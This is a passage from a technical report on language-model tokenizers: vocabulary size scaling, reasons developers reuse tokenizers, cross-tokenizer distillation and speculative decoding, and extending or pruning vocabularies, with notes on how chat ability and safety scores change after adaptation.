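Computation is only half of the problem, because the model also has to learn the rarer tokens. Tao and colleagues therefore trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, and with 4,000 to 96,000 entries, to find the best vocabulary for each computing budget. The best size grew with the budget, but more slowly than the rest of the model:

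best number of vocabulary parameters ∝ N^0.83

Under the paper's scaling rule, a model with ten times as many non-vocabulary parameters should have about 6.8 times as many vocabulary parameters (10^0.83). The number of vocabulary entries grows more slowly because larger models also use a longer vector for each entry. Between Llama 2's 7-billion and 70-billion versions, the vectors double in length, so the number of entries should grow about 3.4 times. For the 70-billion version, the paper predicted a best size of at least 216,000 entries, nearly seven times the 32,000 that Meta used. By the same rule, the 7-billion version should have had about 64,000.

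The researchers tested this by training 3-billion-parameter models on equal computing budgets. Raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 entries improved accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 29.1% to 32.0%. This result supports a moderate vocabulary increase in a fairly small model. The 216,000 figure is a much bolder claim because it extends the law to a model about 60 times as large as any used to fit it.

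Later evidence on small models is mixed. Lopardo and colleagues trained models of 130 and 350 million parameters in five languages, with vocabularies from 8,192 to 114,688 entries, and found no significant relationship between vocabulary size and performance overall. This is compatible with the scaling law, because the best vocabulary size for models this small should lie inside that range, so scores should rise and then fall.

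English was the exception. Among the 350-million-parameter models, average scores with BPE rose from 39.6% with a vocabulary of 8,192 entries to 41.7% with 98,304. But the embedding matrices also grew from 17 million parameters to 201 million, a large increase for models of this size. Each English model also trained on the same number of tokens (7 billion), so the ones with larger vocabularies saw more text. In Thai, the larger vocabulary did slightly worse with BPE (29.5% against 30.2%) and clearly worse with Unigram (27.8% against 30.5%), though with only four models this could be chance.

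Several developers have since moved to vocabularies of 200,000 entries or more, which is about the size the scaling law recommends for large models, though they did so partly to cover more languages. Neither of the October 2026 studies can show whether these developers chose well, because Meister and colleagues hardly varied vocabulary size and Lopardo's models are much smaller than commercial ones.

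## Why do developers keep a tokenizer they could replace?

A developer with a trained model has little choice, because the model's weights only work with the tokenizer it was trained with. A developer starting a new model could pick any tokenizer, but many reuse an old one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Reuse avoids several technical inconveniences, most of which now have workarounds. Developers rarely publish their reasons, so how much each inconvenience influences them mostly has to be inferred.

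### Why a trained model needs its own tokenizer

SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model, receives "Hello world" as the numbers 9906 and 1917. It looks up those two rows of its embedding matrix, which training has shaped to represent "Hello" and " world". If a new tokenizer split the text at the same place but numbered the tokens 89694 and 91078, the model would respond as if the user had typed " Peel.languages", because those numbers belong to " Peel" and ".languages" in SmolLM3's vocabulary. Its answers would be scrambled too, because when the model outputs 9906 for "Hello", the new tokenizer would turn that number into some other string.

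Renumbering alone is easy to fix. The developer moves each row to its token's new position in both matrices, and the model works exactly as before. Strings that the old vocabulary lacks are harder to handle. If the new tokenizer had a single token for "Hello world" and the old one didn't, there would be no row to move. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, found that Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Mistral NeMo's of 131,000 have only about 71,000 tokens in common. A developer who gives Mistral NeMo the Llama 3 tokenizer therefore has to invent values for about 57,000 rows.

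The layers between the input and output embedding matrices have also adapted to the old tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo the Llama 3 tokenizer and estimated embeddings for the new tokens from those of the tokens both tokenizers share. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. Mistral NeMo had learned to calculate with single digits, while the Llama 3 tokenizer groups up to three digits into one token. The altered models often answered with a single digit when the correct answer was longer.

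This constraint applies when a developer continues training from older weights, but not when they start from random weights. It is the best-documented reason for keeping a tokenizer, because it follows directly from how the model works.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, the student learns only from the token that actually came next. In distillation, the teacher also supplies a probability for every other token in the vocabulary, so the student can learn that *sofa* would have been almost as likely as *couch*. At each position, training reduces this quantity, summed over all tokens t:

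loss = Σ p_teacher(t) × log(p_teacher(t) ÷ p_student(t))

The distillation formula compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the same token at the same point in the text. If their tokenizers differ, some tokens exist in only one vocabulary, and the tenth token of a text may end at a different letter in each model. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues write in *X-Token* (2026) that this effectively limits students to teachers from the same family. A company that wants to distil its existing large model into new small ones therefore has a good reason to keep that model's tokenizer.

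One way around this is to train the student on text the teacher generates. That works with any pair of tokenizers, but the student is no longer trained on the probabilities of the words the teacher didn't output.

Researchers have also worked out how to compare probabilities across tokenizers. An earlier method, GOLD, pairs tokens that have the same spelling, then pairs the rest by how probable they are. It fails badly on numbers. Llama 3 has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, none of which exist in Qwen3's vocabulary, so GOLD can pair a token like *201* with an unrelated one. A Llama student with a Qwen3 teacher scored 2.56% on GSM8K, compared with 12.89% for one with a weaker teacher that shared its tokenizer. Sreenivas and colleagues avoid these mismatches by linking *201* to Qwen3's *2*, *0* and *1*, with most of the weight on the *2*.

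Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, compare the models only over stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both. Where the student has one token for 201 and the teacher has three, they multiply the teacher's probabilities:

p(201) = p(2) × p(0 after 2) × p(1 after 20)

Changing only the last digit gives the teacher's probabilities for 200 to 209, which the student can also learn from. All other possibilities go into a single remainder, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

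The table shows average accuracy on five tests after further training on the same text. The teachers with the same tokenizer were Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

| Student | No teacher | Same tokenizer | Qwen3 4B (CSD) | Phi-4-mini (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.8% | 31.0% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.2% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 29.0% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini may simply be better teachers, which could hide any harm from the tokenizer mismatch. Still, the results show that a better teacher can matter more than a shared tokenizer. The tests were mostly in English, and the largest student had 8 billion parameters.

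In another form of distillation, the student model writes the text and the teacher model scores it. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (June 2026) found that most cross-tokenizer methods did not suit this form, though Yang and colleagues list several newer ones that do. Distillation is therefore a weaker reason to keep a tokenizer than it was two years ago.

### Speculative decoding and merging

Speculative decoding uses a small model, the drafter, to speed up a large one. A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, so the drafter proposes a few and the large model checks them together. If the drafter gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement in a way that keeps the probability of the final text exactly the same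 as if the large model had written it alone. Comparing p and q also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, which favours drafters from the same family.

Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*, give three ways round the requirement, all of which preserve the large model's probabilities:

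- The software converts the draft to text, splits it again with the large model's tokenizer and accepts the tokens that match what the large model itself picks. Hugging Face's main library now does this by default when the vocabularies differ.
- The drafter may propose only tokens that both vocabularies contain. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) calls this method the state of the art and says that it is widely used.
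- The software adds up the probabilities of all the ways the drafter could have spelled a token of the large model. More drafts pass the check, but the number of spellings grows exponentially with the token's length, so this is practical only for drafters with short tokens.

Timor and colleagues measured how many tokens per second Gemma 2 9B generated with two drafters. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

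| | No drafter | Vicuna 68M (different vocabulary) | Gemma 2 2B (same vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, temperature 0 | 27.7 | 37.5 | 26.0 |
| News articles, temperature 1 | 27.4 | 35.1 | 31.6 |
| Long documents, temperature 0 | 13.4 | 23.8 | 30.5 |
| Long documents, temperature 1 | 13.3 | 24.1 | 26.8 |

The Vicuna drafter is about 30 times smaller than the Gemma one, so the two differ in speed and accuracy as well as vocabulary. At a temperature just above 0, three of the four runs with a drafter were slower than without one, so the gains depend on the settings. Timor and colleagues acknowledge that a well-optimized drafter with the same vocabulary as the main model may still be faster. But a developer can train such a drafter for any new model, and some, including DeepSeek with V3, build a drafting module into the model itself. Changing the tokenizer then only prevents them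 from reusing an old drafter.

Merging combines two models by averaging their weights. Averaging row 1917 of one embedding matrix with row 1917 of the other makes sense only if both rows represent the same token. Goddard and Fernandes Neto built their method partly to give two models the same tokenizer before a merge. But the ability to merge with older models is a weak reason for a developer training a new base model to keep an old tokenizer. Merging works best between models fine-tuned from the same base, and those will share a tokenizer anyway.

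### Stored text, scaling fits and customers

Developers usually tokenize their training text once and store the resulting numbers, so a new tokenizer means processing the whole collection again. Entrants who use their own tokenizer in one contest for small language models have to do this, according to instructions hosted on Mintlify. The work is tedious but doesn't prevent a switch, provided the developer has kept the original text. If one processor core handles a million tokens a second, 10 trillion tokens take about 2,800 core-hours. By comparison, OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on much more expensive chips to train the larger gpt-oss model.

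Records of earlier training runs are harder to reuse with a new tokenizer. Developers train small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a large one. If the losses are per token, a new tokenizer shifts the curve even when the model is equally good. Measuring loss in bits per byte largely solves this, and Lim and Chieu (2026) use it for that reason in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*. But other rules of thumb also count tokens, such as the common guideline to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter. With the two tokenizers from the contest in the first section, that means 48 bytes of text per parameter for the smaller vocabulary and 74 for the larger. A careful developer would have to repeat some small runs to learn which figure to trust.

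Customers also have settings that count tokens. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it listed the new tokenizer among the changes that customers should plan for. If an 800-token answer grows by 35%, it becomes 1,080 tokens, and software with a 1,000-token limit cuts it off. Programs that summarize a long conversation once it reaches a set number of tokens start doing so earlier. AI Beat (2026) reports that the official advice was to raise both settings before switching, and adds that customers should measure their use of prompt caches again. The caches are not a reason to keep a tokenizer, because they hold vectors computed by one model and any new model has to fill them again.

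These problems mostly arise when a new tokenizer raises token counts, so switching to a more compact one, such as o200k, largely avoids them. Customers' settings evidently did not prevent Anthropic from adopting a tokenizer that raised counts, but it is unknown whether they have delayed other changes.

### Engram: a memory tied to the tokenizer

DeepSeek's Engram module, introduced in 2026, could make tokenizers harder to replace. It adds a large table of learned vectors to a model. At each position, the module takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a hash function (a fixed formula that maps any input to a number in a given range) to turn each sequence into row numbers. It then fetches those rows from the table, so the model can look up information about a common phrase instead of computing it in its layers.

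DeepSeek's formula starts from the token numbers, so changing the tokenizer maps the same phrase to different rows and makes a trained table useless. Lim and Chieu followed DeepSeek in giving the module about 35% of all parameters, compared with about 13% for the two vocabulary matrices in the 8-billion-parameter example from the first section.

Their remedy, published in July 2026, is to compute the row from the bytes of the phrase. Each byte has a value h, b is a fixed base and M is the number of rows. For a phrase of n bytes:

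row = (h₁ × bⁿ + h₂ × bⁿ⁻¹ + … + hₙ × b) mod M

The software doesn't have to go through the bytes every time. It stores the result for each token and joins two pieces x and y with a simple rule:

hash(xy) = hash(x) × b^(length of y) + hash(y)

For example, let *a* be 1, *b* be 2 and the base be 10. One tokenizer splits *aabb* into *aa*, *b* and *b*, with stored values 110, 20 and 20. Joining them gives 110 × 10 + 20 = 1,120 and then 1,120 × 10 + 20 = 11,220. Another tokenizer splits the text into four letters, with values 10, 10, 20 and 20. Joining the first two gives 10 × 10 + 10 = 110, and the remaining steps again give 11,220. In a table of 1,000 rows, both results map to row 220.

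Lim and Chieu made two further changes. They put everything in one table, where DeepSeek keeps separate tables for sequences of two and three tokens, because a phrase can be two tokens long under one tokenizer and three under another. They also look up single tokens, because another tokenizer may split the same text into several.

These changes did no visible harm. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.6% on nine tests without the module, 60.5% with DeepSeek's version and 61.2% with the new one. Lim and Chieu trained each model only once, so the last two scores are effectively equal. Oddly, both versions with the module did about 7% worse in bits per byte on Wikipedia text than the model without it.

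They then trained a table as part of a 7-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, froze it and attached it to a new 0.7-billion-parameter model that used SmolLM2's tokenizer. The table improved the small model's average accuracy from 56.0% to 58.4% and its bits per byte from 0.821 to 0.811. It hardly helped when the small model could look up only single tokens, so the benefit came from longer phrases. They did not compare it with a table trained for the small model's own tokenizer, so it is unclear how much of the benefit is lost by switching tokenizers. The experiments used only English text.

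A developer has to adopt the byte formula before training the table. Even then, the model's ordinary embeddings depend on the tokenizer as much as before.

### Neglect, or good enough?

Perhaps many developers keep a tokenizer because they don't think much about it. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue that the field treats tokenizers as an afterthought. They concede that reuse is often a sensible default when compatibility, distillation or engineering effort matters most. But they argue that replacing a tokenizer is a one-time job for the developer, whereas a bad one makes every request longer for as long as the model is in use.

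Some argue that current tokenizers are good enough, since they compress text well, training with them is stable and tests show little difference between them. Alqahtani and colleagues reply that the tests are too narrow. More than 90% of common words are single tokens under any of the usual tokenizers, so differences can appear only in the remaining text. The researchers expect larger differences for languages with many word endings, specialist fields and text that mixes languages.

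Others think redesigning tokenizers is pointless because models that read raw bytes, or learn to split text during training, will soon replace them. The counterargument is that byte models must process much longer sequences and that learning the splits could make training unstable. Alqahtani and colleagues present no experiments of their own, so their paper is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of how much a new tokenizer would help.

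*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence both for keeping a tokenizer and for replacing it. The study trained models with six existing tokenizers on mostly English text. At 2.7 billion parameters, average scores on English reasoning tests ranged only from 54.7% to 56.3%, so a developer who tests only in English would see almost no reason to switch. The same models differed much more after fine-tuning for translation between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese. On an error scale where lower is better, the model with the tokenizer of Aya 23, a multilingual model, scored 6.8 and the one with GPT-2's scored 9.6. Even a much smaller model with the Aya 23 tokenizer, nominally 350 million parameters but 566 million with its large vocabulary, scored 8.7, better than the 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer.

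It is hard to tell from outside whether developers keep a tokenizer because they are satisfied with it or because they haven't given it much attention. *wHy DoNt YoU jUsT uSe ThE lLaMa ToKeNiZeR??* (2024), a post from the French AI company Pleias, attributes the reuse of tokenizers to "disinterest in tokenizers." It notes that tokenization came up 25 times in the abstracts of that year's largest computational linguistics conference, while benchmarks came up 1,103 times. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that StableLM-2, one of the models built on GPT-4's vocabulary, keeps OpenAI's ID numbers for all 100,256 ordinary tokens. A new model gains nothing from having those particular numbers, so its developers probably copied the file unchanged.

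### What developers say

Lotz and colleagues, several of whom work at Apple, write that the cost of designing and testing a new tokenizer "likely explains" why some developers borrow one. They add that developers rarely document their reasoning. For instance, the OpenAI engineer who commented in the company's tokenizer code mentioned possible improvements to o200k but didn't explain why later models kept it. Distillation from earlier models and shared software are plausible reasons for OpenAI's choice, but both are guesses.

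In *The Smol Training Playbook*, the SmolLM3 developers at Hugging Face advise using an existing tokenizer if one of the right size covers the model's languages and subjects well, and training a new one otherwise. They found plenty of good candidates. On Wikipedia articles, four popular tokenizers used between 1.41 and 1.59 tokens per word in English and between 2.15 and 2.35 in Arabic. The developers also warn against copying the latest model's tokenizer without checking it on one's own text.

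Reasons for changing a tokenizer are easier to find than reasons for keeping one, because a company has to explain a change that affects its customers, but nobody asks it why a tokenizer stayed the same. Arcee and Anthropic, for example, both gave reasons for the changes described earlier.

The playbook discusses inertia, though only for AdamW, the algorithm that most developers use to update a model's weights. One of its developers jokes that people keep AdamW because they are lazy. The more serious explanation is that AdamW works well and that it's "always a bit scary to change such a core component", especially when a proper test requires a very long training run. The same reasoning would apply to a tokenizer, which a developer also has to choose before the expensive run begins.

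## Can new vocabulary be added to a trained model?

Developers can add tokens to a trained model, and many do this to adapt an open model to a language whose text its tokenizer splits into many pieces. They keep the old vocabulary and add from a thousand to more than 80,000 new tokens. Text in the target language then needs fewer tokens, so it takes less compute to process and more of it fits in the context window. But the model must be trained to use the new tokens, and that training can damage its English and its ability to chat.

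Vocabulary extension has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Choose the new tokens, usually frequent strings in the target language that the old vocabulary lacks.
2. Add merge rules so that the tokenizer actually produces them.
3. Add a row for each new token to the input and output matrices, and fill it with starting values.
4. Train the model further on text in the target language.
5. Prune old tokens that the adapted model won't need, so that the matrices don't grow.

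### Starting values

The simplest useful starting value is the average of the old pieces' embeddings. The toy tokenizer from the first section splits *lowest* into *low* and *est·*. Suppose a developer adds *lowest·* as a single token, and the embeddings have three numbers each:

low = (2, 0, 4)

est· = (0, 6, 2)

lowest· = ((2 + 0) ÷ 2, (0 + 6) ÷ 2, (4 + 2) ÷ 2) = (1, 3, 3)

The layers above have learned to work with vectors like these, so they can make some sense of the new one. Writing the new token is harder for the model than reading it. Suppose the model uses the same matrix for output, and its final vector just before the word is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying this vector by each row gives scores of 6 for *low*, 2 for *est·* and 4 for *lowest·*. The new token is then about 14% as likely as *low* (e⁴ ÷ e⁶), so the model will usually still write the word in two pieces. The same happens with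 other words, because an averaged row's score is always the average of its pieces' scores, and word endings score low at the start of a word.

Averaging also ignores order. If the old tokenizer splits *boathouse* into *boat* and *house*, and *houseboat* into *house* and *boat*, the two new tokens start with identical embeddings.

The model's own activations can supply better embeddings for new tokens. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that a model reassembles split words in its layers. They take the activation at a word's last piece and insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it is given. If the model outputs the whole word, it has evidently put the pieces together, and the word gets its own token. A conversion learned from the old vocabulary turns the activation into the token's embedding.

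The method also finds useful parts of words. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model has assembled *Lay* by the first layer and the full name by the fifth. Adding such partial words as tokens shortens more text than adding only whole words, because partial words also occur in words missing from the sample.

These starting values beat simpler ones, including averages, by about 20 points in several languages with non-Latin scripts. But Mehta and colleagues trained only the embeddings, on at most 20,000 short texts, so training had little chance to correct poor starting values. The choice probably matters less with longer training. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier comparisons in which averaging did about as well as more elaborate methods.

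### Tokens that the tokenizer never produces

The usual way to choose new tokens is to train a separate tokenizer on the target language and append whatever the old vocabulary lacks. Some of the appended tokens are useless. Purason and colleagues give the example of a tokenizer that splits *information* into *inform* and *ation*, while a separately trained tokenizer might build the word from *infor* and *mation*. Adding those two tokens doesn't change how the word is split, because the old merges come first in the list and produce *inform* and *ation* before the new merges apply.

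Some appended tokens can never be produced through merges, whatever the text. Running the tokenizer on each token's own string detects them, because the result is something other than that one token. Across 70 languages and four tokenizers, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the appended tokens failed this test on average.

Their alternative is to continue the original BPE training. The old tokenizer splits a sample of the target language, and BPE then merges the resulting tokens as usual. Every new merge therefore starts from pieces the tokenizer actually produces, and none of the new tokens failed the test.

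A token that can occur may still be too rare to be useful. Purason and colleagues added 32,000 tokens to Qwen2.5's vocabulary and tokenized 10,000 documents in each language. Of the appended tokens, 20.9% never appeared, compared with 7.0% of the tokens added by continuing the tokenizer's training. The same text took 9.6% more tokens on average with the appended tokens than with those from continued training. For Llama 3 the difference was only 2.7%, partly because its tokenizer skips the merges when a whole word matches a vocabulary entry, so it can use some tokens that merges can't produce.

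With Qwen2.5, the improvement averaged about 10% for languages in Latin script and 11% for Cyrillic, but almost nothing for Chinese and 2.3% for a group of 20 languages in other scripts, including some that needed it most because they have the highest premiums. A likely reason is that the old tokenizer has few merges for those scripts, so new merges have little to conflict with.

### Removing old tokens

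Pruning can break a tokenizer in a similar way if it removes a token that only looks unused. In the toy vocabulary, the tokenizer needs *es* and *est* to build *est·*. Neither appears in the sample as a separate token, but removing either would make *est·* unreachable. Purason and colleagues therefore remove only tokens that no other merge uses, starting with the least frequent. At first, only *low* and *est·* qualify. Removing *low* makes *lo* removable too.

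Removing 32,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary by frequency alone and then refilling it by continued training left 2,309 tokens unreachable, while the safer order left none.

Much of a multilingual vocabulary is unnecessary in a model for one or two languages. Purason and colleagues removed 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with no noticeable loss on Estonian and English tests. Such pruning could matter most for very small models like Google's smallest Gemma 3, where embeddings make up 170 million of the 270 million parameters. However, pruning causes text in every other language to split into more pieces.

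They also tested whether extending the vocabulary improves the model. They replaced 16,000 of Llama 3.2's tokens with Estonian ones and trained the model on 24 billion characters, half Estonian and half English. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same text with its original tokenizer.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Bytes per token, Estonian | Training tokens | Translation into Estonian (0 to 1) | Reading test, Estonian | Reading test, English |
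|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2.64 | – | 0.635 | 44.1% | 74.2% |
| Old tokenizer | 2.64 | 7.2 billion | 0.835 | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| Appended tokens | 4.21 | 5.4 billion | 0.818 | 51.1% | 66.0% |
| Continued BPE training | 4.46 | 5.3 billion | 0.822 | 48.7% | 65.0% |

The further training taught the model Estonian, and the new tokens made that training 26% shorter. The new tokens did not improve the scores, and translation was slightly worse with them. Differences of about three points on the reading tests could be chance. English reading scores fell by eight to ten points with every tokenizer, so the new vocabulary can't be the main cause of that drop.

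An older experiment found a gain in quality as well. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) compares three versions of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, on an Arabic knowledge test. The version with the old vocabulary scored 36.5, the one given Arabic tokens all at once scored 38.5, and the one given them gradually scored 40.7. TinyLlama uses Llama 2's small vocabulary, which covers Arabic very poorly, so new tokens could help more than they could for Estonian in Llama 3.

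### Matching the original model's attention

New tokens also change how a model processes the words around them, because attention layers combine information from all the tokens so far. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) uses this effect to train the new embeddings. It runs two copies of a model on the same text, one with the old tokenizer and one with the extended tokenizer, and adjusts the new embeddings until attention behaves the same way in both.

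An attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token up to the current position. The two copies have different tokens, so their vectors can't be compared one by one. The method instead cuts the text at places where both tokenizers have a boundary, and adds up the contributions within each segment:

contribution of a segment = sum over its tokens of (attention weight × token's vector)

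Suppose the old tokenizer splits *methane* into *met* and *hane*, which contribute (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) to a later position, for a total of (0.3, 0.4). If *methane* is a single token in the new vocabulary, training adjusts its embedding until that token alone contributes about (0.3, 0.4). The loss is the average mismatch over all pairs of segments.

The comparison doesn't need the model's final predictions, so the software can stop partway through the layers. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl used only the first 12 layers of Gemma 3 12B for it. They added more than 80,000 tokens to improve the model's Ukrainian. This raised the average text per token from 2.98 to 4.44 characters or bytes (they don't specify which), so the same text needed about a third fewer tokens. They left the old embeddings and all the layers unchanged. All the tests were in Ukrainian or involved translation to or from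 it.

| Gemma 3 12B | Training time | Choosing answers | Generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | – | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| New tokens, starting values only | – | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| New embeddings trained to predict text | 7 hours | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| New embeddings trained to match attention | 7 hours | 77.27 | 11.81 |

(The starting values are weighted averages of tokens with similar meanings. The third column is average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, and the fourth is an average score for translation and summaries.)

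After seven hours of training, the model scored within a point of the original on multiple-choice questions. Another three and a half hours of ordinary next-token training barely improved the other version, so training it longer would probably not have closed the gap.

The average for generated text doesn't show an important loss in translating long documents from English into Ukrainian, where the score fell from 14.36 to 8.70. The score for translating from Ukrainian into English rose slightly, from 26.32 to 27.89. The model reads the new tokens about as well as the old ones but is much worse at writing long Ukrainian texts with them. However, its score rose on a different test of translation into Ukrainian.

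Smaller models recovered less. Gemma 3 4B's average score across Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili fell from 58.26 to 55.23 on multiple-choice tests and from 10.76 to 6.14 on generated text. The method can't teach a language, because it only copies what the original model does. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl intend it as a warm-up before further training of the whole model, though they ran few experiments on that stage.

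### An Indian model with 32,000 new tokens

For a model released in 2026, the Indian company Gnani.AI extended the vocabulary of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a base model with about 30 billion parameters and 131,072 vocabulary entries. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company continued the tokenizer's BPE training on eight Indian languages and added 32,000 tokens, which required 172 million more parameters.

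Mean fertility fell 38.6%, from 3.55 to 2.18 tokens per word. Gujarati improved most, from 3.61 to 1.91, and Hindi least, from 2.05 to 1.66. Romanized text still needs many more tokens. Tamil takes 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and 6.0 when romanized.

The new rows started as averages, as in the example above. To check whether the model could still handle English, Raj and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short text and random guessing scores 25%.

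| Stage | HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% |
| New rows added as averages | 71.5% |
| New rows trained, old rows drifting by mistake | 34.0% |
| New rows trained on Indian languages only | 50.0% |
| New rows trained on 90% Indian languages, 10% English | 79.0% |

The model got worse at English even before any further training, although the old rows had not changed. Every new output row takes some probability from the old ones, which can distort predictions in any language. One of the new tokens, a space followed by a line break, was also faulty. It had a bad starting value and appeared often in English text. The team had removed the merge that produced it, but the software could still find the token by looking up the whole string.

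The drift in the third row of the table came from weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The developers had set the old rows' gradients to zero, which kept those rows from learning but not from shrinking. Over 8,000 steps the old rows changed by about 4%, enough to bring the model's performance in English close to chance. The developers then restored the old rows to their original values after every step.

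This stage used about 3 billion tokens and 139 processor hours. Training the whole model further took about 1.27 trillion tokens and 35,000 processor hours. Average accuracy on tests in Indian languages rose from 41.1% to 46.8%, while the average on nine English tests fell from 70.6% to 68.0%. The largest English loss was on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, from 64.8% to 54.8%. Raj and colleagues did not train a version with the old tokenizer, so their results don't show how much of either change is due to the new tokens. The Estonian experiment suggests that further training accounts for most of both changes.

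They also built an extension of 64,000 tokens but did not adopt it, citing the extra embedding parameters and slightly worse fertility for Malayalam (2.85 instead of 2.77). Mean fertility fell to 2.10, only 3.6% below that of the smaller extension. Their report places this test before the final choice of vocabulary in one passage and after it in another. If it came afterwards, adopting the larger vocabulary would also have meant repeating expensive training.

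The Tamil result of Meister and colleagues is another reason for caution with large extensions, because adding many tokens made predictions worse when there was little text to learn them from. Gnani had far more text. Its main training stage included 17 billion tokens of Marathi, the least of any of its eight languages. A developer with only a few megabytes of text in a rare language could not count on Gnani's outcome.

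### Chat ability and safety after an extension

Gnani added new tokens to a base model and then taught it to chat, so the tokens were present throughout instruction tuning. A developer who starts from a chat model usually has only ordinary text in the target language, not conversations, and training on that text can undo the model's instruction tuning.

In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) added 10,000 tokens to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. The adapted models generated text in these languages two to six times as fast but became much worse at following instructions in English.

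Two repairs helped without further training. Yamaguchi and colleagues merged the weights of the adapted model's layers with those of the original, and they copied back the original rows for the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Together these repairs raised accuracy on instruction-following by 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 13 for Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1, leaving out these few copied rows lowered accuracy on English school arithmetic from 58% to 37%. Even with both repairs, they report a 16-point loss on instruction-following compared with the original chat model.

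The further training can do this kind of damage without any new tokens. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues trained OLMo 2 chat models on 200 million tokens of plain text in languages such as Nepali and Igbo, without changing the vocabulary. English chat and instruction-following scores fell by an average of 34.1% at 7 billion parameters and 32.3% at 13 billion. Freezing the half of the weights that mattered most for English conversations reduced the losses to 5.9% and 4.7%.

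There is less evidence on safety. The 2024 study used translated versions of three tests. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen and ImplicitHate measure whether it gives harmless sentences a higher probability than hateful ones. The extended models mostly scored better than the originals in the target languages. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose TruthfulQA score fell by 14 points after extension. With the two repairs, the score rose to slightly above the original.

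Much of the improvement may reflect a better grasp of the language, since a model that barely understands Amharic can't tell a hateful sentence from a harmless one. None of the three tests measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. The 2025 study used an English safety suite that includes such requests, and the models with frozen weights outscored every other adapted version, but they had no new tokens. Gnani's finished model was right on 86.5% of IndicSafe, the set of sensitive questions in South Asian languages described earlier, but there is no comparable score for a version with the old vocabulary.

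The effect of added tokens on refusals is still unknown. Chat models can often follow instructions even when the text is split into tokens in unusual ways, which is some reason to expect refusals to carry over. But a new token is a harder case because its embedding did not exist during safety training. A researcher could isolate the effect by training two copies of a chat model on the same text, adding new tokens to only one, and comparing how they respond to the same harmful and harmless requests.

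### Covering more languages from the start

A developer can avoid most of this work by planning for new languages in advance. *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All* (Abagyan, Salamanca et al., 2025) proposes building the tokenizer for more languages than the first training run will use. When the developer later adds one of those languages, its tokens already exist, so the developer doesn't have to change the merges or enlarge the matrices.

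"One Tokenizer to Rule Them All" compares a tokenizer built for more languages than the model is pretrained on with tokenizers built only for the pretraining languages. After the models were adapted to new languages, judges preferred answers from those with the broader tokenizer more often, by up to 20.2%. The gain was up to 5% for languages that neither the tokenizer nor pretraining had covered. Performance fell little in most of the original languages.

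This seems to conflict with the finding by Meister and colleagues that models predicted untrained languages worse when the tokenizer had entries for them. But Meister and colleagues tested their models before any adaptation, when those entries were still untrained, whereas Abagyan and colleagues tested theirs after training on the new languages. Until that training happens, the spare tokens are a liability, because any text in these languages will use embeddings that the model has hardly learned.

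The extra parameters add little to the size of a large model, but proportionally more to a small one. It is harder to decide years ahead which languages will need the space.

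## Can the whole tokenizer be replaced, or removed, after training?

Developers can give a trained model a different tokenizer, or convert it to work directly on bytes. They can compute embeddings for a new vocabulary in about a minute without any training, but the model then predicts text noticeably worse and may lose most of its ability to do arithmetic. Further training recovers most of the lost performance. For the largest published conversions, this takes about 1% as much text as the original pretraining.

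### New embeddings without any training

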